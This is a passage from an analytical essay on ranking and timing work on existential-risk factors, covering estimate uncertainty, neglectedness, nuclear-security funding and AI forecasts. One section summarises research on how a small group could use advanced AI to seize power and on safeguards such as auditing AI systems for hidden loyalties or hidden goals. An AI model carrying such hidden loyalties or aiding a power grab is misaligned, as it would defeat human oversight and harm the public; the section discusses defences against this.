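Suppose the best estimate of factor A's importance is three times that of factor B. For each factor, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a tenth of the estimate and ten times the estimate. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate.

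In base-10 logarithms, the two estimates differ by log 3 ≈ 0.48, and each has a 90% interval that extends 1 unit either side of its middle. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side, so each standard deviation is 1/1.645 ≈ 0.61. The standard deviation of the difference between the two is √2 times as large, or 0.86. The chance that A is truly more important is therefore the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below 0.48/0.86 ≈ 0.55, which is about 71%.

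For a 95% chance that A is more important than B, A's estimate would have to be about 26 times B's. The chance that the top-ranked factor is the most important falls as the list gets longer. If A is compared with four other factors, each with the same estimate as B and an equally wide error, the chance that A is the most important of the five is only about 42%.

That is still more than twice the 20% that a random choice would give. Because A and B have equally wide errors, A's expected importance remains three times B's. Someone who can support only one of them, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, should choose A, though that choice may well be wrong. So a rough estimate can be better than no estimate, provided it carries some information.

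Assuming that the errors are independent may understate how reliable the ranking is. If everyone's estimates are too high because they think the world is more fragile than it is, the error affects A and B alike and doesn't change their order. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the chance that A is truly ahead rises from 71% to 89%. Something similar happened in the tournament, where participants who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for others.

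When the errors are unequal, the ranking can also depend on whether it uses medians or averages. If B's interval ran from a hundredth to a hundred times its estimate, a few very high possible values would raise its average to about six times A's. B would then rank second by median but first by average. Expected value is the average, so a ranking by expected value depends on the extreme values that people are worst at judging.

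### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) includes this sort of uncertainty in a full comparison between spending on resilient foods and spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people in every area. Resilient foods are foods that could be produced without much sunlight, such as mushrooms. They would matter in a nuclear winter, when the loss of crops could lead to a permanent collapse of civilisation.

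Such a comparison requires estimates of the chance of an agricultural catastrophe, the chance that it does permanent damage, and how much a given sum would lower that chance, along with the equivalent estimates for AI. The team used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every uncertain input from its assumed range and calculates which option does more good per dollar. The model's confidence in an option is the share of draws in which that option does more good per dollar.

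In a version that took some inputs from a survey of global catastrophe researchers, Denkenberger and colleagues found about 84% confidence that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than AI safety work. In the two-factor example above, A's estimate would have to be about seven times B's to give the same confidence.

The 84% reflects the team's and surveyed researchers' uncertainty about the inputs, but not possible mistakes in the model's structure or in the ranges themselves. If the ranges were too pessimistic about what money can do for AI safety, every draw would share the error. Denkenberger and his co-author Ross Tieman belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on resilient foods. They may well know more about what food research could achieve than about AI, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

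The companion study *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* shows how to test this dependence. In it, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AI safety with preparations for a disaster that shuts down industry. AI safety came out ahead only when they moved four inputs to their most pessimistic 5% at once in one model, and seven in the other. Their claim was only about marginal value, and they still thought that AI safety was the more important problem and deserved more money in total.

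### Factors that might do harm

If an estimate of a factor's benefit is ten times too high, strengthening the factor still helps, but if the estimate has the wrong sign, people spend money making matters worse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that strengthening some factor would lower total existential risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance that it would raise it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so a factor with a much smaller effect that is certain to lower risk could rank higher.

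The best-known dispute is over economic growth. Ord lists stagnation as a risk factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth also shortens the time humanity spends with dangerous technology and too little protection against it. The opposing view is that growth produces the dangerous technology, and that faster growth leaves less time to learn to control it.

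An example with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts a hundred years, with a risk of 0.2% a year, or about 18% in all. If growth doubles in speed, the stage lasts fifty years. If the yearly risk stays the same, the total falls to about 10%. If the yearly risk doubles because discoveries come twice as fast, the total is still about 18%, and if it triples, the total rises to about 26%. Whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk therefore depends on how strongly the yearly risk responds to the speed of growth, and there are no historical data on that for existential risks.

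Strong global institutions raise a similar problem. They could enforce a ban on dangerous research everywhere, or keep the peace between great powers. But Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry worry that a programme to secure humanity's existence would globalise power, and Ord himself counts an irreversible totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. Suppose such institutions cut the combined risk of all other existential catastrophes from 15% to 12%. Total risk would still rise if they raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to more than about 4.4%. People who study the question could easily disagree about whether that chance would be 2% or 6%.

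"Growth" and "strong institutions" may be too broad to classify as either raising or lowering existential risk. Growth in vaccine production and growth in the power to design viruses both add to national income. A body that inspects laboratories has much less scope for tyranny than a world government with an army. Ranking narrower factors would settle some of these disputes, but there would be even less evidence about each one.

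### Whether the value of the future changes the order

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (David Thorstad, 2023) questions estimates of how much good it does to lower existential risk, which a ranking by risk leaves out. Nick Bostrom had argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years.

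Thorstad replies that this treats cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those billion years, as something people can easily reduce. Even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20%. A tiny cut in cumulative risk therefore requires a huge cut in the risk per century, and people alive now have little influence over most of those centuries.

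Thorstad also objects that many calculations ignore background risk. Even if we prevent a pandemic, other catastrophes could still cut the future short, which limits how much we gain. *High risk, low reward* shows that if every century has the same value and the same risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but the future it protects is shorter in expectation.

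Assumptions about future risk can greatly change a cost estimate. One existing model of a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risk by 1% gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When Thorstad added a background risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the programme lowered risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

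None of this affects the order of projects that lower risk only in this century. Each reduces the chance of losing the same future, so their values are all multiplied by the value of that future. If that future were worth a thousandth as much, the order would stay the same, though a donor might then prefer malaria nets to any of these projects.

The ranking can change when some effects last longer than others. For example, a project might cut this century's risk by 10%, while an institution cuts risk by only 1% but does so in every century. The table gives the value of each in units of v, using Thorstad's formulas. In the last row, risk is high this century and then falls permanently, a view known as the time of perils. Ord holds a version of this view, and Thorstad thinks it is poorly supported.

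| Risk without either | 10% cut this century | 1% cut in every century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1% in every century | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% this century, 0.1% afterwards | 20 | 10 |

Both values are two hundred times as high in the last row as in the first, but their order is the same. The order reverses between the first and second rows because a lasting improvement has more future to protect when later risk is lower. The level of risk in later centuries therefore matters when comparing slow, durable factors such as institutions with quick projects.

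Future population size could also change the ranking. Thorstad cites projections in which birth rates stay low and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. He notes that wars and famines that kill many people but not everyone might then affect the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Peace between great powers would therefore be worth more than its effect on existential risk alone. Underground refuges would gain no comparable value, because they save a few survivors and don't otherwise reduce the death toll.

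## Whether neglected factors deserve more weight

Importance and tractability are hard to estimate, but neglectedness seems to require only counting money and people. Longtermists give it a lot of weight because the first people to work on a problem usually make the easiest gains. An extra dollar should therefore achieve more on a factor that few people work on than on an equally important one that already has a large budget.

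Suppose that spending x dollars a year on a factor lowers total existential risk by k × ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm and k depends on how important and tractable the factor is. Every doubling of the budget then lowers the risk by the same amount, about 0.69k, whether the budget grows from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The next dollar lowers the risk by k/x, so it does twice as much good if funding falls by half.

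### Where the logarithm comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for logarithmic returns in a series of essays in 2014. He began with a single problem that stays unsolved until total spending on it reaches some threshold. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest power of ten, so as an approximation he treated every doubling of spending within a plausible range as equally likely to solve the problem.

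For example, solving a problem might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million then has a one in three chance of solving it. Raising it from $10 million to $100 million has the same chance but costs ten times as much. Before any money is spent, the eleventh million is therefore worth about ten times as much as the hundred-and-first. The gap is smaller for people who have already spent the money and failed, because failure rules out the lower costs and makes the higher ones more likely. Their next million has about a 2% chance of success after $10 million and about a 0.4% chance after $100 million, so it is worth about five times as much after $10 million.

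Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument to whole fields, such as a branch of research or a campaign for several related laws. He assumed that the problems in a field vary in difficulty by several powers of ten, that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single success is worth far more than the others. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold range of difficulty they work through contains about as many problems as the last, with about the same total value, but takes ten times as many resources.

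Some evidence fits this. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that this may have other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor proxy for progress. But if young fields do have square-root returns, halving the budget makes the next dollar worth only 41% more, rather than the 100% more implied by logarithmic returns. Many of the factors that longtermists call neglected are young fields, so their neglect may justify only the smaller increase in weight.

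### Ord's proportional rule

Ord advises spending on each risk in proportion to its size when nothing is known about tractability. This rule is for dividing the whole world's budget. Critics of *The Precipice* have pointed out that the book does not prove the rule, and that Cotton-Barratt, whom Ord credits with the point, had offered a similar rule only as a conjecture.

Logarithmic returns supply a proof. Under the best division of a fixed budget X, the next dollar must be worth the same everywhere. Otherwise, moving a dollar from a worse use to a better one would lower the risk further. So k/x must be equal for every factor, which means that factor i receives

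xᵢ = X × kᵢ / (sum of all the k's)

If two factors have k values of 3 and 1 and the world has $40 million to spend on them, the first should get $30 million and the second $10 million.

This gives Ord's rule only if the k's are proportional to the sizes of the risks. They are if each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of every risk, which is what "equal tractability" has to mean here. That can't stay true forever, because enough doublings would remove more than all of the risk. A more realistic assumption is that each doubling removes, say, 10% of the remaining risk. Then a risk that would be ten times as large as another at equal spending should get about seven times the money, which is still close to Ord's rule. With square-root returns, however, the ideal shares are proportional to the squares of the k's, so the two factors above should get $36 million and $4 million.

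A single donor should take into account what others already spend, rather than divide their own gift in these proportions. If the world already spends $38 million on the first factor and $2 million on the second, the next dollar does over six times as much good on the second, even though its k is only a third as large, so a small gift should go entirely to the second. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* records Ord's own advice that individuals and small groups will probably do best by concentrating on a single risk.

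### Objections to the three-factor formula

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* defines the three factors so that their product is the value of an extra dollar:

- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The formula is therefore true of every problem by definition, so it can't show on its own how that quantity changes as a budget, x, grows. Neglectedness always falls in proportion to 1/x, but tractability may change too, though it stays constant if returns are logarithmic. A neglected factor deserves extra weight only if its tractability isn't correspondingly lower.

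*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a reason to think that tractability varies less than importance or neglectedness. In its model, the value of an extra dollar of research is t × B/z, where B is the yearly benefit of a solution and z is total spending on the problem so far. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and t to tractability. If there is a 50% chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level, t is 0.5/ln(100), or about 0.11. If reaching a 50% chance would take ten thousand times the present level, t is about 0.054. A hundredfold error about difficulty therefore changes the estimated value of an extra dollar only by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt excludes problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that nobody could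 solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* includes two further objections. The first is that money is a poor measure of effort. Two pandemic projects might cost $1 million each and achieve very different amounts, but measuring neglectedness by spending would count them equally. This seems right, so a field full of ineffective projects can be more neglected than its budget suggests.

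The second is that people should aim for the ideal allocation instead of asking what one more dollar would do given everyone else's choices. If returns diminish, the two approaches largely agree. Donors who each give where the next dollar does the most good will together move towards the ideal allocation, because they stop favouring a factor once its k/x has fallen to that of the others. If returns increase, donors who look only at the next dollar may never start funding a factor that would be well worth funding on a large scale.

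### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had funded work on international security since 1984. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that in early 2021 the foundation announced a last round of nuclear grants, ending in 2023. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* puts the closing grants at over $30 million between 2020 and 2023. Ord says that MacArthur had provided about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, losing that 45% makes the next dollar 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as valuable.

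That figure depends on what x includes, since diplomats and weapons inspectors also affect the chance of nuclear war. If charitable grants made up only a tenth of the relevant effort, MacArthur's exit reduced the total by 4.5% and made the next dollar worth about 5% more. Counting only the grants makes sense if outsiders do something that officials can't. Ord thinks they do, and credits this kind of work with helping convince the American government to create New START.

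In Cotton-Barratt's model of research, z is everything spent on a problem so far, and past discoveries remain when a funder leaves. The next dollar of research would therefore be worth about the same just after the exit as just before it. The 1.8 figure applies better to work that somebody has to keep doing, such as advising officials.

Other funders also entered the field. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, after counting new funders such as Longview. As a rough guide, suppose the field had been receiving $20 million a year. MacArthur's 45% would then be $9 million, roughly what its closing grants paid per year. Losing all $9 million would make the next dollar worth 80% more, but a gap of $5 million would make it worth only a third more.

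MacArthur's exit could even have made the next dollar less valuable. A field may need a minimum number of trained people before it can advise governments or teach successors, and Ord reports that nuclear experts have had to leave for other careers. Suppose a field achieves nothing on less than $12 million a year, and above that lowers risk by k × ln(x/12), where x is its annual budget in millions. If its budget falls from $20 million to $11 million, an extra $500,000 achieves nothing. An extra $5 million gets the field working again and lowers risk by 0.29k, compared with 0.22k for the same gift before the exit. A small donor would therefore do better to give elsewhere unless others will close the rest of the gap, while a large donor has a better opportunity than before. Toma also argues that large multi-year commitments allow innovative work that small, restricted grants don't, so the same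 sum in smaller grants may not replace what MacArthur gave.

It is unclear how much of the gap remains. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reports that grantees from the programmes MacArthur was closing thought the nuclear field had been hit hardest, because it had so few other funders. Two large announcements in 2026 did little to fill the gap. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) committed $100 million over five years to security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, but did not list nuclear weapons. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and Temasek Trust launched a "Global Coalition for Nuclear Philanthropy", but its purpose is to spread nuclear power. Adding up grants found by searching for "nuclear" would therefore wrongly suggest that the gap was closing.

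### When neglect is a poor guide

Before giving a neglected factor more weight, a donor needs to know why it is neglected, because sometimes people tried and found that nothing worked. If factor A receives a tenth as much money as factor B and their k's are equal, the next dollar does ten times as much good on A. But if there is a 90% chance that funders neglected A because nothing can be done about it, and a 10% chance that its k equals B's, the expected value of the next dollar is the same for both.

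The MacArthur case is fairly reassuring on this. The foundation said that its nuclear programme was always time-limited and that it decided to wind the programme down after a midpoint review. An evaluation published by the foundation found that grantees had some notable successes, although the programme ended "at a sensitive moment". A well-informed funder's decision to leave is still some evidence that it saw better uses for the money. The foundation wasn't running out of funds, and it plans to pay out about $190 million more than its baseline over 2027 and 2028, according to its *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*.

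Existential risks are also neglected because most of the people who would benefit from reducing them haven't been born, and so can't vote or pay for the work. This explains low spending without implying that the work is hopeless.

Diminishing returns may also be less common than they look. The US National Institutes of Health once planned to limit how many grants a scientist could hold, arguing that extra money for a laboratory achieves less and less. *Rule of 21*, a case study on the Calling Bullshit website, shows that the agency's graphs didn't establish this, because both axes were logarithmic. Suppose doubling a laboratory's budget triples its output, and doubling it again multiplies output by 2.5. The curve flattens on such a graph, even though the second doubling adds more output per extra dollar than the first. This example doesn't prove that returns increase, but similar graphs for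 a security factor could easily mislead a donor.

Neglect can also disappear once people notice it. Cotton-Barratt assumed that other funders wouldn't react to a donation, and believed this was approximately correct. But he allowed that a donation might attract other funders over the medium term by showing that the area is worthwhile, and might displace them over the long term by leaving fewer good opportunities.

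This matters most for the smallest fields. If ten donors each hear that a field has $1 million a year and each give it $1 million, the average million they give is worth about a quarter of the k/x estimate they relied on. If the field already had $100 million, the average million would be worth about 95% of the estimate. Donors who respond to an advertised gap therefore need to know who else is responding.

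### Targeted and broad work

Neglect is one of Ord's main reasons for preferring targeted work to broad work. Arguments for broad work often appeal to history, and EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several of them. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and spends his life studying the Devil. He would have done more good by contributing to science or economic growth. The researcher Brian Tomasik thinks an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed that world peace, wisdom and good institutions would matter.

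Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century. Altruists in 1500 and 1800 could not have targeted these dangers, so their example may be misleading. He adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. If returns are logarithmic and the ratio is 20,000, broad work would have to be 20,000 times as effective as targeted work at equal funding for its next dollar to do as much good. People who disagree greatly about how useful each kind of work is can therefore still agree that the next dollar should go to targeted work.

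Most of that money, however, pays for things like schools and ordinary government, which people want for other reasons. Whether to count it depends on what a donor would fund. A general gift to schools adds to an enormous budget, while a programme that teaches future officials about nuclear crises might have almost no budget. But this reasoning can make any cause look neglected if someone describes it narrowly enough. The logarithm describes fields containing many different problems, so the count should include all the work that would use up the same opportunities.

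In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) make a more selective case for what they call indirect work. Better education could produce voters who demand better policies on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and better forecasting could reveal dangers earlier. But they accept Ord's point about crowding. Many of these aims greatly benefit people alive now, so governments and charities already pursue them, and extra effort may achieve little. They are especially doubtful about attempts to permanently improve humanity's values or political institutions, because so many people have been trying for thousands of years.

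But they make exceptions for long-term forecasting, which is quite neglected, and for the health systems of many poor countries, which have far too little money. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie found that more than half of countries fell short of the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations. Raising every country to that standard would help the world detect and contain a pandemic wherever it began. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that, on most estimates of the risk, this would save more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, even counting only its effect on extinction risk. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument convincing.

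This supports broad work less than it may seem to. Greaves and Tarsney mostly compare indirect work with the best ways of helping people now, not with targeted work on existential risk. Improving health systems is also indirect but not very broad, since it bears mainly on one risk. Forecasting is the better example because it could help with many risks. Their argument does show that neglectedness varies too much within broad work to be summarised by a single figure.

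The advantage that Ord thinks targeted work gains from being neglected would also shrink if people followed his advice. If funding for targeted work grew a hundredfold while broad funding stayed the same, the ratio of broad to targeted funding would fall from 20,000 to 200. Greaves and Tarsney note that the usual case for work on existential risk rests on its value at present levels of spending, and doesn't show how quickly that value would fall as spending rose.

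### Safeguards against an AI-enabled seizure of power

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, whereas AI systems might do the same work for whoever controlled them. They recommended safeguards such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and preventing a few people from having sole access to the most powerful systems. A seizure of power that led to permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so these safeguards could be a security factor.

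The neglect probably doesn't mean the work is hopeless, since the danger depends on recent technology and few people had reason to study it before. But counting only specialists in AI-enabled coups would overstate the neglect. Courts, elections and the norms that keep armies out of politics make coups harder in general, though they might fail against plotters who no longer needed human soldiers. Researchers who look for hidden goals in AI systems are also developing methods that could reveal a hidden loyalty.

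The first few safeguards might also achieve less than later ones that close the remaining gaps, because one laboratory that audits its systems does little to stop a group that controls another. If so, a factor's small budget would be a reason to act on a larger scale or leave the work to others, rather than to expect cheap gains.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now places the use of AI to concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems, alongside loss of control over AI. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the intended goals and keeping them in check), but only tens on many other risks. If 50 people worked on safeguards against seizures of power, the next person would do as much good there as in alignment and control even if k were only a twentieth as large. If 80,000 Hours' advice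 drew in another 150 people, k would need to be a fifth as large for the same to hold.

The Hewlett Foundation's $100 million shows why it is hard to judge how neglected seizures of power are in 2026. The money will fund work on protecting critical infrastructure, on vulnerabilities in new technologies, and on rules for governing those technologies. None of these areas is specifically about seizures of power, though the third could include rules on who may control advanced AI. The factor probably still receives far less specialist work than alignment and control, but that judgement rests on rough figures, and a few large grants could quickly make it wrong.

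## Deciding what to pursue first

Deciding what to work on this year takes more than good estimates of every factor's marginal value, because a deadline, like the one for replacing New START, can be a reason to work on a less important factor first.

Suppose a team has two possible projects. Reforming an international health body would lower total existential risk by 1 percentage point and take five years, and the work could start at any time in the next decade. A treaty would lower the risk by 0.3 points and take two years, but the negotiations close in three years. If the team reforms the health body first, it gains 1 point and misses the treaty. If it starts with the treaty, it can do both, but the reform is delayed by two years. If that delay adds 0.1 points of risk, the net gain from doing the treaty first is 1.2 points.

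In symbols, let V be what a project is worth if the team does it first and V′ what it is worth if the team does it second. Project B should then come before project A if

V(B) − V′(B) > V(A) − V′(A)

The order depends on how much each project loses by waiting. The treaty loses all of its 0.3 points and the reform only 0.1. If the reform would lose more than 0.3 points by waiting, the team should start with the reform and give up the treaty. A team big enough to do both at once doesn't have to choose, so the order matters most where skilled people are scarce.

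### Ord's argument about timing

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to delay this work and four to do it early.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. In each case she could have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

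Course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading the wrong way, is more valuable when done early. If a movement is training hundreds of specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay adds more people with the wrong training.

Self-improvement should also come early, because that leaves more years to use the result. Ord's examples include a degree, better time management and political influence. He counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. For an organisation, the most important improvement may be lowering its risk of collapse.

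Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase the supply of labour much faster, since some recruits will bring in others, and Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours later. But growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

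Ord is least sure about serial depth, the number of stages that have to happen one after another. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Similarly, astronomers have to find an asteroid before anyone can deflect it. Research that needs many such stages has to start early, but the business examples Ord knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

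These reasons favour working first on direction, skills, money and influence, which people can later apply to whatever turns out to matter, and working on specific risks later. Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, moving one person from specific research to growth would make their work a hundred times as valuable. Ord did not base these figures on a model, and he asked for someone to build one.

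He did allow for some early research on specific risks, which can show whether a risk is credible and make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. A movement that never does anything concrete is also hard to keep together.

The argument's weakness is that people can use it to justify more preparation every year. A movement that only recruits people to recruit others won't prevent any catastrophes, so it needs a date for switching to direct work. The right date depends on when the danger will arrive.

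### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice*, Ord advises giving priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. People can put off work on later risks, but not on those that strike soon. Later risks will probably also get more resources as humanity grows richer and more people notice the danger. Nearsightedness, discussed earlier, also makes it easier to see what to do about a risk that is close.

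A sudden catastrophe unfolds too quickly for the public and governments to react. They have decades to respond to climate change but might have only weeks to respond to a fast-spreading pandemic. A risk is sharp if smaller disasters of the same kind are unlikely to come first as warnings.

These tests can favour a smaller risk over a larger one. Suppose one danger carries a 0.5% risk in the next ten years and another a 5% risk in the 2080s. If returns are logarithmic, the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the total work that will be done on it before the danger would strike. If the later danger will receive a hundred times as much work, a dollar spent on the earlier one does ten times as much good. If it will receive only five times as much, a dollar spent on the later one does twice as much good.

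The tests can also conflict, and Ord's critics pointed out that he gives no rule for combining them. For example, climate change is already under way, but it is slow and comes with plenty of warning, while advanced AI might arrive later but cause its worst damage the first time it goes wrong.

All three tests are partly ways of guessing how much other people will do in time without being asked. It is better to estimate this directly where possible. Someone who has already estimated the work a risk will receive before it strikes shouldn't also give it extra priority for being soon, because that would count the same neglect twice.

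### A danger that might come early

Ord's 2014 essay mostly treats AI as arriving around a certain date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that when the date is very uncertain, an early arrival deserves more attention than its probability suggests. This is because only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while decades of later researchers can help prepare for a late one.

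For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger comes early and an 80% chance that it comes late. Researchers will have put in 1,000 years of work by the early date or 10,000 by the late one. With logarithmic returns, one more year of work raises the chance of success by k/1,000 in the early case and k/10,000 in the late case, where k is a constant. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.0002k for work aimed at the early case and 0.00008k for work aimed at the late one, so preparing for the early case does two and a half times as much good even though it is a quarter as likely.

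The totals include everyone's work up to the deadline, and the early case has the smaller total. People who start early solving the easy problems wouldn't explain this, because that would only leave harder ones for everyone else.

Cotton-Barratt applied the argument to roughly human-level AI, dividing the future into "soon" (within 20 years) and "later" (20 to 70 years away). In his first model, the value v of extra work on each case compares as follows:

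v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of the case, n is how well people can aim today's work at it, and r is the total work it will receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates, including some for h, the work people had already done.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(soon)/p(later) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
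| n(soon)/n(later) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(later)/r(soon) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(later)/h(soon) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Raising the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at any later date, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The ratio becomes p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon), or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

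He took this as weak support for more work on the soon case. The support is weak because the ratio ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate in each of the first three rows, to 153, using the highest. A more solid conclusion is that a low probability isn't enough to dismiss an early arrival.

He also suspected that people avoid such work for a bad reason. Anyone who prepares for a danger that has a 1% chance of coming soon will probably look foolish afterwards, and few people will spend twenty years on that. His full model compares any two risks, so the same reasoning would apply to, for example, a new way of making viruses that might be ten or forty years away.

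### When the forecast changes

Ord based his 2014 advice on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With the same forecast, most of the risk would now, in 2026, be 14 to 24 years away, so the advice would have changed.

Many forecasts have also moved earlier. By 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* treated AGI in under ten years as a serious possibility, and argued that funders should probably be spending more immediately. Forecasters still disagree by decades. Some expect the main danger within five or ten years, while others give dates close to those in the old survey.

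Growth work is worth much more when it has longer to compound. Suppose a movement grows by 20% a year and each recruit needs three years of training. An hour of recruiting then produces about 55 useful hours after 25 years, but only about 1.4 after five. If the recruits are a third less productive than the person who gave up research to find them, the five-year gain disappears.

The table applies Ord's reasoning to two forecasts.

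| Kind of work | Main danger in about 5 years | Main danger in about 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research on specific AI risks | Start now, and assume AI like today's | Do enough to guide later work |
| Course setting | Worth doing if it gives an answer within months | A high priority, even if it takes years |
| Recruitment and training | Retrain experienced people | Recruit students and build new fields |
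| Institutions | Strengthen existing bodies and seek quick agreements | Found new bodies and negotiate full treaties |
| Money | Spend most of it | Invest some of it |

The forecast also affects factors not directly related to AI. If a great-power war does much of its harm by making AI more dangerous, as Ord's estimates suggest, the danger of war over the next five years matters more on the short forecast. A programme to teach schoolchildren about international relations would matter less, because its pupils would still be at school.

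Planning for the average of the two forecasts would be a mistake. If five years and 25 years are equally likely, a ten-year project has an even chance of finishing five years late, even though the average is 15 years. A three-year project would be ready in both cases, so it may be better even if it achieves somewhat less.

The results of Cotton-Barratt's models also change with new dates. His "soon" period ends in 2035. For someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the fifty years after, the first ratio in the table of estimates rises from 0.22 to 1. With his other medians unchanged, work on the soon case is then 15 times as valuable as work on the later case in the first model, and three times as valuable in the second. But those medians are eleven years old and the amount of safety research has changed since, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its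 size.

### Work that makes other work easier

Outbreak detection and containment make each other more valuable, whichever a country builds first. But a prerequisite is useful only if it comes first, just as training inspectors is useful only if it happens before the last inspection.

Suppose a team has T years before a danger arrives. It could spend c of those years on a tool that makes the rest of its work more productive by a fraction g. The tool is worth building if

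(T − c)(1 + g) > T, which means T > c(1 + g)/g

If a team spends two years building a tool that makes its work 50% more productive, it gets more done overall only if it has more than six years in total. With 25 years, it does the equivalent of 34.5 years of work, but with five it does only 4.5, less than it would have done without the tool. A tool that many teams can use becomes worthwhile sooner, since only one of them has to build it.

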